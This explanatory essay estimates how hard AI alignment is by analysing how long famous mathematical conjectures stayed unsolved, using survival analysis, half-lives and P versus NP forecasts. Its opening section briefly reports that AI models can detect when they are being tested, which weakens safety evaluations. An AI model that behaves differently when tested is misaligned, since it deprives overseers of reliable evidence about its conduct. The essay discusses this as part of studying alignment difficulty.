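# How long hard problems take to solve, and what that says about the difficulty of AI alignment

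## Why would anyone use old problems to judge how hard alignment is?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability is a related field that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Researchers disagree widely about how hard either problem is, so some have used the history of other hard problems, especially mathematical conjectures, to make a first estimate. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe or suspect is true but have neither proved nor disproved.

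Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that the literature defines "alignment" in many ways, not all of them compatible. A common definition refers to an AI's goals and values. Scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current research has the narrower aim of getting AI to behave as intended.

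### Why the difficulty is hard to see in advance

Even a precisely stated problem gives little sign of how long it will take to solve. A schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Alignment is harder still to judge, because the version that most worries researchers concerns systems whose work people can no longer check. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the field had not really faced that version yet. People could still read what the models of the time had done and see whether anything was wrong, so good results with those models were weak evidence about later ones. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) had put the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere from very easy to impossible, and warned that the worst cases might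 look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

Alignment is also hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge what the results imply for advanced AI. Experts can usually agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct, but they have no comparable way to check this judgement. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which is making the stand-ins less dependable.

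Interpretability might offer a way around this, since an examiner who could see why a system acts would depend less on how it behaves under test. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists among the field's obstacles that a single neuron often encodes several unrelated concepts, and that researchers have no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete. Without such a measure, it is hard to say what fraction of the work is done. Some developers now use interpretability to supplement their safety evaluations of frontier models, but whether it beats simpler methods remains unclear, according to Bengio and colleagues.

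### Counting other problems instead

A builder who wants to know how long a kitchen will take can add up the time for each task, or look up how long the last twenty kitchens took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for looking at past projects, because people who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic. The twenty kitchens are a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to give it a starting probability.

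That set is empty for alignment, because nobody has aligned a system broadly more capable than people, so forecasters have to use less similar cases. Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is a precedent for a more statistical approach. It used reference classes to help set a starting probability for the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

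Using old problems to judge how hard alignment is means choosing a class of problems, measuring how long they took to solve, and treating alignment as another member of the class, with an assumption needed at each step.

When we choose a reference class, we assume that its members resemble alignment in whatever makes problems slow to solve. But any problem belongs to many classes. Alignment is an open theoretical question, an engineering safety problem, and the subject of a young field that some of its members call preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on its central questions, methods or standards of success. These classes may give different waiting times, and no statistical rule determines which one is right.

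Measuring how long old problems took to solve assumes a representative list of problems and clear dates. The problems people remember may not be typical of the ones people posed. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a medical tutorial, describes such data as running from a well-defined date to a given endpoint. A conjecture usually has both. For alignment, the 2026 essay *How hard a problem is alignment* counts from 2001, with an early work by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Other starting dates are defensible, and there is no agreed description of the endpoint.

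Using old problems to judge how hard alignment is assumes that alignment has a solution, and that future researchers will find solutions at about the pace of past ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) rejects the first assumption. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal says only that solution times in mathematics may inform a first guess about AI problems, to the extent that the two are alike.

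### How to measure waiting times when some problems are still open

Suppose a historian lists ten problems (the numbers are invented). Mathematicians solved six of them, after 5, 12, 20, 40, 70 and 110 years. The other four have been open for 8, 30, 60 and 150 years.

The six solved problems took a mean of 43 years and a median of 30, but these figures leave out the open problems, including one that has already lasted longer than all the others. Hisano and Sornette (2012) describe a similar dispute in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. A 2010 *New Scientist* article used 18 solved problems to forecast when someone would settle P versus NP, and a reader objected that the method included only solved problems.

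Statisticians call the record of an open problem censored, because it shows only how long the problem has lasted so far. Medical researchers constantly work with censored records, since many patients are still alive when a study ends, and the methods they use also apply to open problems. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the standard methods. The central quantity is the survival function, S(t), which for problems is the fraction still unsolved a time t after they were posed.

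The Kaplan-Meier estimator recovers this function from a mixture of complete and censored records. It moves forward through the ages at which problems fell. At each such age it counts the problems "at risk", meaning those still open just before that age whose records reach that far, and multiplies the running estimate by the share of them that stayed open. In symbols,

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

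with one factor for each solution age up to t, where d is the number of problems solved at that age and n is the number at risk. For the ten invented problems the calculation fits in a small table.

| Age at solution (years) | Problems at risk | Share that stay open | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 12 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.788 |
| 20 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.675 |
| 40 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.540 |
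| 70 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.360 |
| 110 | 2 | 1/2 | 0.180 |

The number at risk drops from ten to eight between the first two rows because one problem was solved at 5 years and another has been open for only 8. The historian counts an open problem for as long as there is information about it, then removes it without lowering the curve. The estimate first falls below one half at 70 years, which is the median waiting time and more than twice the median for the solved problems alone. Beyond 110 years, the curve is based on a single problem and means very little.

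The method can be used on things other than patients. *Too much information*, a study of computer programs that solve logical formulas, applies it to runs that stopped before the program had found an answer. The method does require that censoring carry no information about what would have happened next, so an open problem must be as likely to be solved in later years as any other problem that has reached the same age. This is reasonable if records stop only because the historian had to stop somewhere, but not if, for example, people drop hopeless problems from the list.

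### What a constant rate implies

The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone solves an open problem. It may rise or fall as a problem ages. If it stays at λ, the time to solution follows an exponential distribution, with S(t) = e^(−λt). The estimate of λ is the number of solutions divided by the total number of years that all the problems stood open. The invented set has six solutions in 505 problem-years, so λ is about 0.012 a year.

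The mean waiting time is then 1/λ, or 84 years. The half-life, the time by which half of the problems are solved, is 0.69 times the mean, or 58 years. It differs from the 70 years in the table because it comes from a smooth exponential curve fitted to very few data points. The mean is larger than the half-life because a few problems take much longer than the rest. The difference matters when people quote these results, since a mean of 100 years implies a half-life of 69 years, while a half-life of 100 years implies a mean of 144.

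A constant rate also means that a problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved in the next 50 years, which many people find hard to accept. The probability that a problem already open for 100 years stays open for another 50 is S(150)/S(100) = e^(−50λ), the same as the probability that a new problem lasts 50 years. With the invented figures, both problems have a 45% chance of being solved in the next half-century, no matter how much work people have already done on the old one.

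Real problems could depart from this in either direction. The hazard might rise with age as partial results accumulate. Or it might fall, because the problems that stay open longest tend to be the hard ones. This can happen even if each problem's own hazard is constant. For example, half the problems on a list might have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half a 0.5% chance. After 50 years, 8% of the easy ones and 78% of the hard ones would still be open, so about nine in ten of the open problems would be hard. The average yearly chance of being solved among the open problems would have dropped from 2.75% to 0.9%, though no problem had become harder.

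Davidson's framework for forecasting artificial general intelligence, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster lowers the estimate of that chance as years pass without success. Applied to alignment, the same reasoning makes the quarter-century since 2001 mild evidence that the problem is one of the slower ones, and gives no reason to think a solution is due.

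### When, how much work, and whether in time

A distribution of waiting times helps forecast when someone will solve alignment, but how much work alignment needs is a separate question. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the work that made steam engines safe at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over about 200 years. It puts rocketry, from the early theorists to the end of the Apollo programme, at more than three million person-years in 69 years. These are a language model's rough estimates and may be well off, but by these figures rocketry took at least a hundred times as much labour in about a third of the time. Someone who calls alignment "as hard as Apollo" could mean either the time or the labour, and the two readings lead to quite different forecasts.

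Whether anyone will solve alignment before it is needed also depends on how fast AI advances. A solution that took thirty years would come soon enough if dangerous systems were fifty years away, but far too late if they were five years away. The same essay concludes that alignment is probably less work than Apollo, but that the field will very likely not finish in time.

People who argue about difficulty often have different questions in mind. The online essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, whose full title adds that "we likely still die", warns that developers could fail in obvious ways even if alignment is easy. One reply was that such failures are part of the difficulty of solving alignment, and that a charitable reading of Olah's scale already includes them. On that reading, the scale measures the chance of disaster as well as the amount of research, so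 nobody could use records of how long conjectures stayed open to place alignment on it.

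## How long have famous mathematical conjectures stayed unsolved?

Famous conjectures have stayed unsolved for anywhere from two years to several centuries. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists about sixty conjectures proved since 1960, with the years each was posed and proved. Eight of them show the range.

| Conjecture | What it states | Posed | Proved | Years open |
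|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art gallery problem | A third as many guards as corners can always watch a straight-walled room | 1973 | 1975 | 2 |
| Epsilon conjecture | A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce a curve that another conjecture rules out | 1987 | 1990 | 3 |
| Weil conjectures | The number of solutions of equations in finite number systems follows certain formulas | 1949 | 1973 | 24 |
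| Poincaré conjecture | A closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point is a sphere | 1904 | 2002 | 98 |
| Four colour theorem | Four colours are enough for any flat map | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
| Catalan's conjecture | 8 and 9 are the only perfect powers above 1 that are next to each other | 1844 | 2002 | 158 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | For n above 2, no positive nth power is the sum of two others | 1637 | 1994 | 357 |
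| Kepler conjecture | No packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges | 1611 | 1998 | 387 |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. Kang and colleagues used the midpoint when the record gave only a range of years. A proof can also have several dates. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, repaired a gap in it in 1994 and published it in 1995. A difference of one year hardly affects how long Fermat's Last Theorem stayed unsolved, but it would change the epsilon conjecture's wait by a third.

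By the dates in the full list, the median wait was 33 years and the mean was 55. Nineteen of the conjectures were solved in less than twenty years. Seven took more than a century, and the three longest waits (Kepler's, Fermat's and the weak form of Goldbach's conjecture) make up almost a third of the combined waiting time. Kang and colleagues also tested whether waits had become longer or shorter since 1960, and found no significant change.

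A list of proofs can't show how long a new conjecture is likely to stay unsolved, because it leaves out conjectures that are still open and those that turned out to be false, even though a disproof also settles a conjecture. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* describes a conjecture about distances between points in the plane that Paul Erdős made in 1946 and an OpenAI model disproved 80 years later. Three studies have tried to estimate a general rate from records of this kind.

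### From 18 solved problems to a rate of 1% a year

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland made the earliest of the three estimates, in *New Scientist* in December 2010. They took 18 solved problems, calculated what share had been solved within a given number of years, and used that curve to forecast P versus NP. They estimated a roughly 50% chance that someone would solve it by 2024. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, points out that the forecast needed no special insight into P versus NP. It used only the problem's prominence among mathematicians and how long ago it was posed.

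Eighteen problems is a small sample, and all of them had been solved. Hisano and Sornette summarise another objection, from a letter to *New Scientist*, that a single curve of waiting times makes sense only if the process behind it stays the same over the whole period. But the number of mathematicians has grown a great deal over the centuries, and their tools have improved.

Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, both at ETH Zurich, repeated the exercise with more data. They took Wikipedia's list of conjectures, which then had about 160 entries, and looked for the year each one was stated and, for those no longer open, the year it was settled, using original sources where they could. They dropped 16 that they could not date. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open.

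One survival curve shows the waiting times of the 60 solved conjectures, and another shows the ages of the 84 open ones. If people pose and solve problems at a steady pace, either curve determines the other, and the two have the same shape only when waiting times are exponentially distributed. Comparing the curves therefore tests whether the hazard rate, the chance per year that an open conjecture is solved, stays constant as conjectures age.

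The pace increased, however, with the number of new conjectures on the list growing by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. With such growth, a complete list would have many young conjectures for every old one. This list had too few young ones, so Hisano and Sornette concluded that many conjectures with medium-length waits were missing. This is plausible, since a problem that is solved quickly may never become famous. An essay in Quanta Magazine (2019) suggests that if someone proves a conjecture within a few months, its creator should perhaps have thought about it longer before announcing it.

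To reduce the gap between the two curves, Hisano and Sornette removed every conjecture with a wait or an age of less than twenty years. This appears to have left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. The curves then almost coincided, apart from the four longest waits, and they took this as support for a distribution close to exponential. The support is weaker than it sounds, because growth in the number of conjectures pushes both curves towards an exponential shape by itself. They admit that this growth largely hides the true distribution.

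Their last step was a simulation. They generated artificial conjectures at a rate that rose by 2% a year, and gave each one a random waiting time from a chosen distribution. They then adjusted the distribution until the artificial records looked like the real ones, with the same ratio of solved to open problems. They did this with four families of distribution:

- The exponential has a constant hazard rate.
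- In the lognormal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.
- The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a threshold.
- The Burr type III is a flexible family that can allow for extremely long waits.

Hisano and Sornette give the best parameters for each family. The half-lives, means and long-run shares in this table follow from those parameters by standard formulas.

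| Family | Half-life (years) | Mean (years) | Share still open after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 100 | 5% |
| Lognormal | 67 | 137 | 11% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 | 72 | 0.3% |
| Burr type III | 15 | infinite | 15% |

Families with an exponential tail fitted slightly better, but the differences were not significant, and the paper calls it nearly impossible to tell the four families apart with so little data. It uses the exponential because it is the simplest. At the fitted rate of 0.01 a year, an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being solved in any given year.

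The choice of family affects estimates of very long waits more than estimates of the half-life. Three of the four families put the half-life between 60 and 69 years. The Burr family puts it at 15 years, but this is weak evidence against the others because it falls in the range below twenty years, which Hisano and Sornette had removed. Estimates of the chance that a problem lasts 300 years run from 0.3% to 15%, depending on the family, and the data don't show which is right.

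Hisano and Sornette mention about half a dozen solved conjectures that depart considerably from the chosen model. An extreme case is the honeycomb conjecture, that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary. Lipton traces it to 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. If problems were solved at a constant rate of 1% a year, the chance of one lasting that long would be about one in 700 million. A forecaster can still use this rate for an ordinary half-century, but it is a poor guide to how long the worst cases might last.

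### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, the research group behind Bergal's study, also took its conjectures from Wikipedia. It collected them in 2014 and checked in 2020 whether any had changed status. Bergal published the results that April.

The study used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which needs no simulation. Bergal then used a spreadsheet function to fit an exponential to the resulting survival curve and got a half-life of 117 years. She describes the fit as close.

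The spreadsheet function fits a straight line to the logarithms of the points. Bergal left out the final point, at 750 years, because its value was zero, which has no logarithm. The value was zero because the oldest problem on the curve had been solved and none remained. Leaving the point out probably makes little difference, since the fitted curve has only about 1% of conjectures still open at 750 years, and Bergal notes that the missing point seems to fit reasonably well.

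A larger concern is that a simple fit like this gives every point the same weight. The early part of a Kaplan-Meier curve is usually based on many problems and the late part on only a few, so a few very old conjectures can affect the slope of the line as much as a large group of younger ones. A fit based directly on the number of solutions and the years of waiting, as in the invented example of ten problems, would avoid this.

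The AI Impacts study and Hisano and Sornette's both relied on Wikipedia within a few years of each other, so their lists must share many entries, along with any bias in which conjectures Wikipedia's editors included. The AI Impacts result is therefore not independent confirmation of Hisano and Sornette's. The two studies differ mainly in how they turned the dates into a rate.

### Putting the results on one scale

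The two studies' results look more alike than they are because they are different statistics. Hisano and Sornette give a mean wait of 100 years, while Bergal's summary rounds a half-life of 117 years to "about 100 years". The table converts both results, assuming a constant rate as both studies do.

| | Hisano and Sornette | Bergal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 100 years | 169 years |
| Half-life | 69 years | 117 years |
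| Chance of solution in a year | 1.0% | 0.59% |
| Chance of solution in a decade | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Still open after 50 years | 61% | 74% |
| Still open after 100 years | 37% | 55% |

On the same scale, the AI Impacts waits are about 1.7 times as long. The difference isn't enormous for data of this quality, and both studies imply that a remembered conjecture usually stays open for at least several decades. But the choice of rate determines whether a problem posed today is more likely than not to be solved within a century. It is at Hisano and Sornette's rate, but not at the AI Impacts rate.

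Arbesman and Courtland's forecast implies a rate under certain assumptions, though they did not publish one. Most accounts, including MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), date P versus NP from 1971, when the computer scientist Stephen Cook stated it precisely. The year 2024 is 53 years later. If the 50% was the chance that a problem is solved within 53 years of being posed, the half-life is 53 years, and a constant rate would make the mean 76 years. This is the shortest of the three estimates, as one would expect from a sample with no open problems.

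All three are well above the 33-year median in Kang and colleagues' list, though the comparison is rough because that list covers only proofs since 1960.

### The forecasts for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette ended their 2012 paper by forecasting a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP by 2024. They called the earlier estimate of 50% rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. They say they got the 41% by combining the rate of 0.01 a year with the growth in the number of mathematicians.

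The constant rate gives the same number without any growth. Counting from 1971,

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41.

The 41% is the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years, which would have been a sensible forecast in 1971. On the same model, it consists of a 34% chance of a solution before 2012 and a chance of about 7.5% of one between 2012 and 2024. By January 2012, 41 of the 53 years had passed without a solution, so anyone writing then knew that the 34% no longer applied.

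The right forecast for 2012 leaves those years out. The model gave the problem a 66% chance of still being open in 2012, and 7.5% is about 11% of 66%. Because the rate is constant, there is a shorter way to the same answer, which is to count only the twelve years that remained:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 0.11.

The model that Hisano and Sornette preferred therefore implied an 11% chance of a solution between 2012 and 2024, about a quarter of the 41% they published. They don't show their calculation, and the match with 41% when counting from 1971 could be a coincidence. But allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians doesn't produce 41% either, at least in the obvious ways. If the yearly rate of solution was 0.01 in 2012 and rose by 2% a year as the number of mathematicians grew, the chance is 13%. If the rate was 0.01 in 1971 and had been rising at that pace ever since, the chance is 27%.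 A 41% chance in twelve years would need a yearly rate of about 0.044, more than four times what the data supported. It seems most likely that the published figure counts from 1971.

The result can also depend on the starting date. Lipton notes that one can also date the problem to 1956, when the logician Kurt Gödel described a version of it in a letter to John von Neumann. Counting from 1956 raises the 41% to 49% because more years have passed. The 11% stays the same because a constant rate does not depend on a problem's age.

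The same doubt applies to Arbesman and Courtland's 50%. If they used the share of their 18 problems that had been solved within 53 years, they too included decades that were already over. To get a forecast for 2010, they should have taken only the problems that had lasted at least 39 years and counted how many of those were solved in the next fourteen. With only 18 problems in the full set, that would have left them very few to count.

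Hisano and Sornette (2013) published their study in a viewpoints column of *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a journal for a general mathematical audience. By then they had given it a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*, which emphasizes the difficulties over the distribution. They had already written in their 2012 abstract that the data did not allow a meaningful conclusion. People who quote the 100 years or the 41% usually leave this out, though it was the study's main finding.

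### What it means that the problem is still open

P versus NP was still unsolved in June 2024, when *On Trial* (Skuse, 2024) called it one of the most important open problems. In November 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus still listed it among the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

This outcome shifts the balance between the forecasts only a little. It doesn't show that Arbesman and Courtland were wrong, because events given a 50% chance should fail to happen about half the time. It also doesn't show that 11% was right, because almost any low forecast would have fit the outcome too. Suppose someone in 2012 thought the 50% and 11% forecasts were equally likely to be right. Those forecasts implied a 50% and an 89% chance that the problem would stay open, so after 2024 that person should put about 64% on the lower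 forecast and 36% on the higher one. The outcome barely helps to choose between the published forecasts of 41% and 50%, because they are so close.

The argument against the 50% and 41% figures is mostly about how they were reached, and it would hold even if someone had solved the problem in 2023.

Forecasters who can use what they know about P versus NP do not seem to expect a solution soon. The community forecast on Metaculus was September 2072, about 47 years ahead. A half-life of 47 years implies a constant chance of about 1.5% a year, somewhat higher than either study found. Only 21 people had contributed to the forecast, so it is not strong evidence that the historical rates are too low.

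### Should an old problem have a lower chance?

Lipton raises a more basic objection to the constant rate, arguing that the longer a problem has stayed unsolved, the longer we should expect it to remain so. Suppose you come across a problem at a random point in the time it stays unsolved, t years after someone posed it. There is a 75% chance that you are not in the final quarter of that time, in which case the problem will stay unsolved for at least another t/3 years. This is a version of the Doomsday argument, which philosophers have used to estimate how long humanity will survive.

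The two approaches give different estimates for young problems as well as old ones. By the Doomsday reasoning, a problem that has been open for 10 years has a 17% chance of lasting another 50, and one that has been open for 300 years has an 86% chance. The constant rate gives 61% for both. Lipton calculates that the Doomsday figure, which rises with a problem's age, overtakes the constant rate at about 87 years, when both approaches give roughly a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years.

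Lipton leaves the question open. He observes that Hisano and Sornette's estimate is based on data, while the Doomsday reasoning is generic and depends on the encounter being random. That condition is doubtful for P versus NP. Lipton heard of the problem within months of Cook's paper, so by the Doomsday reasoning he should have been almost certain that it would be solved early. He points out that hearing about it so soon was far from random, because he worked in the field.

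We could use data to decide between the two, but one famous problem is not enough. For a better test, Sempere (2023) compiled 206 open conjectures with the year each was posed, and wrote down in advance how many he expected mathematicians to solve. He based his forecast on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has failed to happen in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next. Sempere treats each calendar year as a trial, as Davidson did for artificial general intelligence. A conjecture open for 20 years then has a 4.5% chance of being solved in the coming year, and one open for 200 years has a 0.5% chance.

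Laplace's rule is nearly the same as the Doomsday reasoning. Both give a conjecture that has lasted a century about a 67% chance of lasting another 50 years. For P versus NP in 2012, Laplace's rule gives a 22% chance of a solution by 2024 if the problem dates from 1971, and 17% if it dates from 1956. These estimates are higher than the 11% from the constant rate, because the rule gives younger problems a higher chance of being solved and P versus NP was still fairly young, but they are well below 41%.

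Sempere ran simulations to estimate how many of the 206 conjectures on his list would be solved. The table compares his ranges with the average number of solutions that each of the two constant rates would give for the same list.

| Years from the start | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Average at 1% a year | Average with a half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 10 | 6 |
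| 10 | 23 to 40 | 20 | 12 |

After three years, the forecasts are too close together for the count to distinguish them well, since a constant rate of 1% could easily produce eight or nine solutions by chance. They are further apart after ten years, when a count of about 12 would be hard to reconcile with Laplace's rule, and a count in the thirties with either constant rate. Sempere planned to check after three, five and ten years, so his most useful count is due around the start of 2033. AI systems that solve conjectures may raise that count for reasons unrelated to these rules.

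## How far can those figures be trusted?

For famous, precisely stated problems, a rate of 0.6% to 1% a year is probably right to within a factor of about two. It is much less reliable for open questions in general, or for a single problem that has already lasted a long time. The main sources of error are how people remember problems, the growing number of conjectures, changes in how fast mathematicians work, and the mixture of easy and hard problems on one list. Some of these make waits look too long and others too short, so they partly cancel.

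### Which problems people remember

Lists of famous conjectures overstate how long problems typically take to solve, because problems that are solved quickly rarely become famous. Bergal adds that especially hard conjectures may become better known because they are hard, which would have the same effect.

If every problem had the same constant chance of being solved, it would be easy to correct for quickly solved problems missing from the record. If the true rate is 2% a year, the half-life is 35 years. If nobody records problems solved in their first ten years, the survival curve stays flat for ten years and then drops at the normal rate, so the half-life appears to be 45 years. Measuring from year ten gives the right rate. Hisano and Sornette's twenty-year cut works this way. But if problems differ in difficulty, the missing ones are mostly the easy ones, and measuring from a later year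 doesn't correct for their absence.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. We need to include easy problems as well as hard ones when we estimate how long a new question will take. But we should compare a problem that has resisted 25 years of work with others that lasted at least that long, and lists of famous conjectures cover those best.

Hindsight can also make waits look too short. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. An unanswered question from 1750 may be missing from the record, although it would add more than 250 years of waiting without a solution. In a small sample, one such omission can change the result a great deal. If the historian with ten invented problems forgets the oldest open one, which had been open for 150 years, the Kaplan-Meier median drops from 70 years to 40, and the half-life at a constant rate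 drops from 58 years to 41.

Lists of conjectures can also miss young open problems, because an open conjecture takes time to become well known, while a solution attracts attention immediately. The twenty-year cut appears to have removed 18 solved conjectures from the list that Hisano and Sornette used, but only four open ones. If so, the list contained four open conjectures from the previous two decades, when more mathematicians were working than ever before. A list with too few young open problems has too large a share of solved ones, which makes the rate look too high.

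Bergal also thinks people remember very recent solutions better than older ones. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the rate. The extra solutions on the list raise it, but many of them came after very long waits, which lowers it. She doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

An old copy of a list of unsolved problems would help, because its editors could not have known which ones mathematicians would later solve. Sempere suggested taking Wikipedia's list from 2015 and counting how many of its problems have been solved since. He didn't do it because checking each problem is slow and he was tired of the work after compiling his own list.

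### Why growth makes solved problems look quick

The number of conjectures on the list that Hisano and Sornette used grew by about 2% a year. This growth shortens the waits among solved problems even if no problem gets easier. Most problems on a growing list are young, and a young problem can count as solved only if someone solved it quickly. For example, a conjecture posed in 1990 and solved by 2012 waited at most 22 years.

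We can calculate the size of the effect by working out how many solved problems waited τ years. We assume that the number of new conjectures per year grows at a rate g, and that each open conjecture has a constant chance λ of being solved in a year.

1. Only problems posed at least τ years ago can have waited that long. Because of growth, their number is smaller than the number posed up to today by a factor of e^(−gτ).
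2. The chance that a problem falls at age τ is proportional to λe^(−λτ).

Multiplying the two gives

number with wait τ ∝ e^(−gτ) × λe^(−λτ) = λe^(−(λ+g)τ).

The waits of solved problems therefore follow an exponential with rate λ + g, and their mean is 1/(λ + g). With λ = 0.01 and g = 0.02, solved problems have a mean wait of 33 years and a median of 23, although the true mean is 100 years and the true half-life is 69. So the median of 33 years among the proofs that Kang and colleagues collected does not contradict the much longer half-lives in the other two studies.

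Under the same assumptions, the ratio of solved to open problems should be λ to g, or 1 to 2 with these numbers. After their cut, Hisano and Sornette had 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones, a ratio of 1 to 1.9. That ratio gives λ = 0.02 × 42/80, or 1.05% a year, and this close match is the best support for their rate. But the full list has 60 solved conjectures and 84 open ones, which gives 1.4% a year. The cut should not have changed the ratio, because in this model the waits of solved problems and the ages of open ones have the same distribution.

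The curves in their paper fit less well. Apart from the four longest waits, both curves after the cut follow a line that falls by 2% a year, but a solution rate of 1% and growth of 2% should make them fall by 3% a year. On the steeper line, about 9% of the remaining conjectures would have lasted more than a century, compared with 20% on the line in the paper. Taken literally, a fall of 2% with growth of 2% implies a solution rate of zero, which can't be right for a list with dozens of solved conjectures.

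One explanation is that the number of conjectures that became famous grew by less than 2% a year. If the curves fall by 2% a year and the ratio is 42 to 80, growth was about 1.3% and the solution rate about 0.7%. That makes the half-life 100 years, fairly close to the 117 years Bergal found. Another explanation is the shortage of medium-length waits, which Hisano and Sornette noticed themselves. The solution rate could be from 0.7% to 1.4%, depending on which features of their data we trust.

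Lipton gave two figures for how old a problem must be before the constant rate begins to conflict with the Doomsday reasoning. The better figure is 87 years, which he calculated from Hisano and Sornette's 1% rate. He got the other, 43 years, by reading their 2% line as a solution rate. But the slope of these curves includes growth, and Hisano and Sornette had drawn that line to show the effect of growth alone.

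Growth distorts any average over solved problems alone, including the one behind Arbesman and Courtland's forecast. The Kaplan-Meier estimate in Bergal's study avoids this distortion because it counts both the open and the solved problems at each age.

### More mathematicians and better tools

In a February 2011 letter to *New Scientist*, D. Bolton objected to using a single curve of waiting times for a changing profession. If Bolton is right, the historical average rate of solving problems is too low for the present, and forecasts based on it are too long.

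Hisano and Sornette found some evidence for this. The number of solutions on their list grew by 3.5% a year, while the number of problem statements grew by 2%. If the chance of solving an open problem were constant, solutions would in the long run grow only as fast as open problems. The difference of 1.5 percentage points means the chance doubled about every 46 years.

Bolton's objection could raise the current rate by about three-quarters and reduce the half-life from 69 years to below 40. If the total number of solutions grows by 3.5% a year, the latest year accounts for about 3.5% of the 42 solutions, or about 1.5. That is 1.8% of the 80 open problems, compared with the earlier figure of 1.05% for growth of 2%.

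The evidence for the faster growth is weak, however. If people remember recent solutions better, the rate of solving will seem to rise even when it doesn't. The paper's growth formulas also contain at least one mistake. For the year 2000, the formula for all stated conjectures gives about 14, while the formula for the solved ones alone gives about 69.

The proofs that Kang and colleagues list don't show the same acceleration. They list 12 from 1960 to 1979, 20 from 1980 to 1999 and 28 from 2000 to 2019. That number grew by about 2% a year, the same rate as the number of new conjectures, so it gives no sign that the chance of solving a given conjecture has risen.

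The steady waiting times that Kang and colleagues reported are weaker evidence, because their test could easily have missed a large change in productivity. By the formula above, doubling the solution rate from 1% to 2% would eventually shorten the mean wait among solved problems only from 33 years to 25. Kang and colleagues also had averages for just 32 separate years, and those averages vary widely. The two proofs from 1976, for example, came after waits of 21 and 124 years.

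### Easy and hard problems on one list

Assuming a constant rate means assuming that every conjecture is equally hard, which is certainly wrong. Suppose that half the problems on a new list each have a 10% chance of being solved each year, and the other half a 0.1% chance. The average chance is then about 5% a year. After 50 years, more than 99% of the easy problems but only 5% of the hard ones will have been solved, and the average chance for those left will be about 0.2% a year.

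A forecaster who saw only the totals would find that 52% of the problems had been solved in 50 years. A constant rate of 1.5% a year fits this exactly, but it gives each remaining problem a 52% chance of being solved in the next 50 years, when the true chance is 5.5%. It also understates the chance that a new problem will be solved within five years, giving 7% when the true figure is 20%. So even if a constant rate describes a whole list well, it can overstate an old problem's chances almost tenfold.

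Real problems probably don't divide so sharply, but the data are compatible with considerable differences in difficulty. Two of the four families that Hisano and Sornette could not tell apart (the lognormal and the Burr) allow the chance of a solution to fall as a problem gets older.

Laplace's rule, which Sempere is testing, can be read as assuming that problems vary in difficulty. Suppose each problem has its own constant yearly chance of being solved, and that chance is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Then the average chance among problems still unsolved after n years is 1/(n + 2), which matches the rule. This assumes far too many easy problems, since half of all new conjectures would be solved in their first year.

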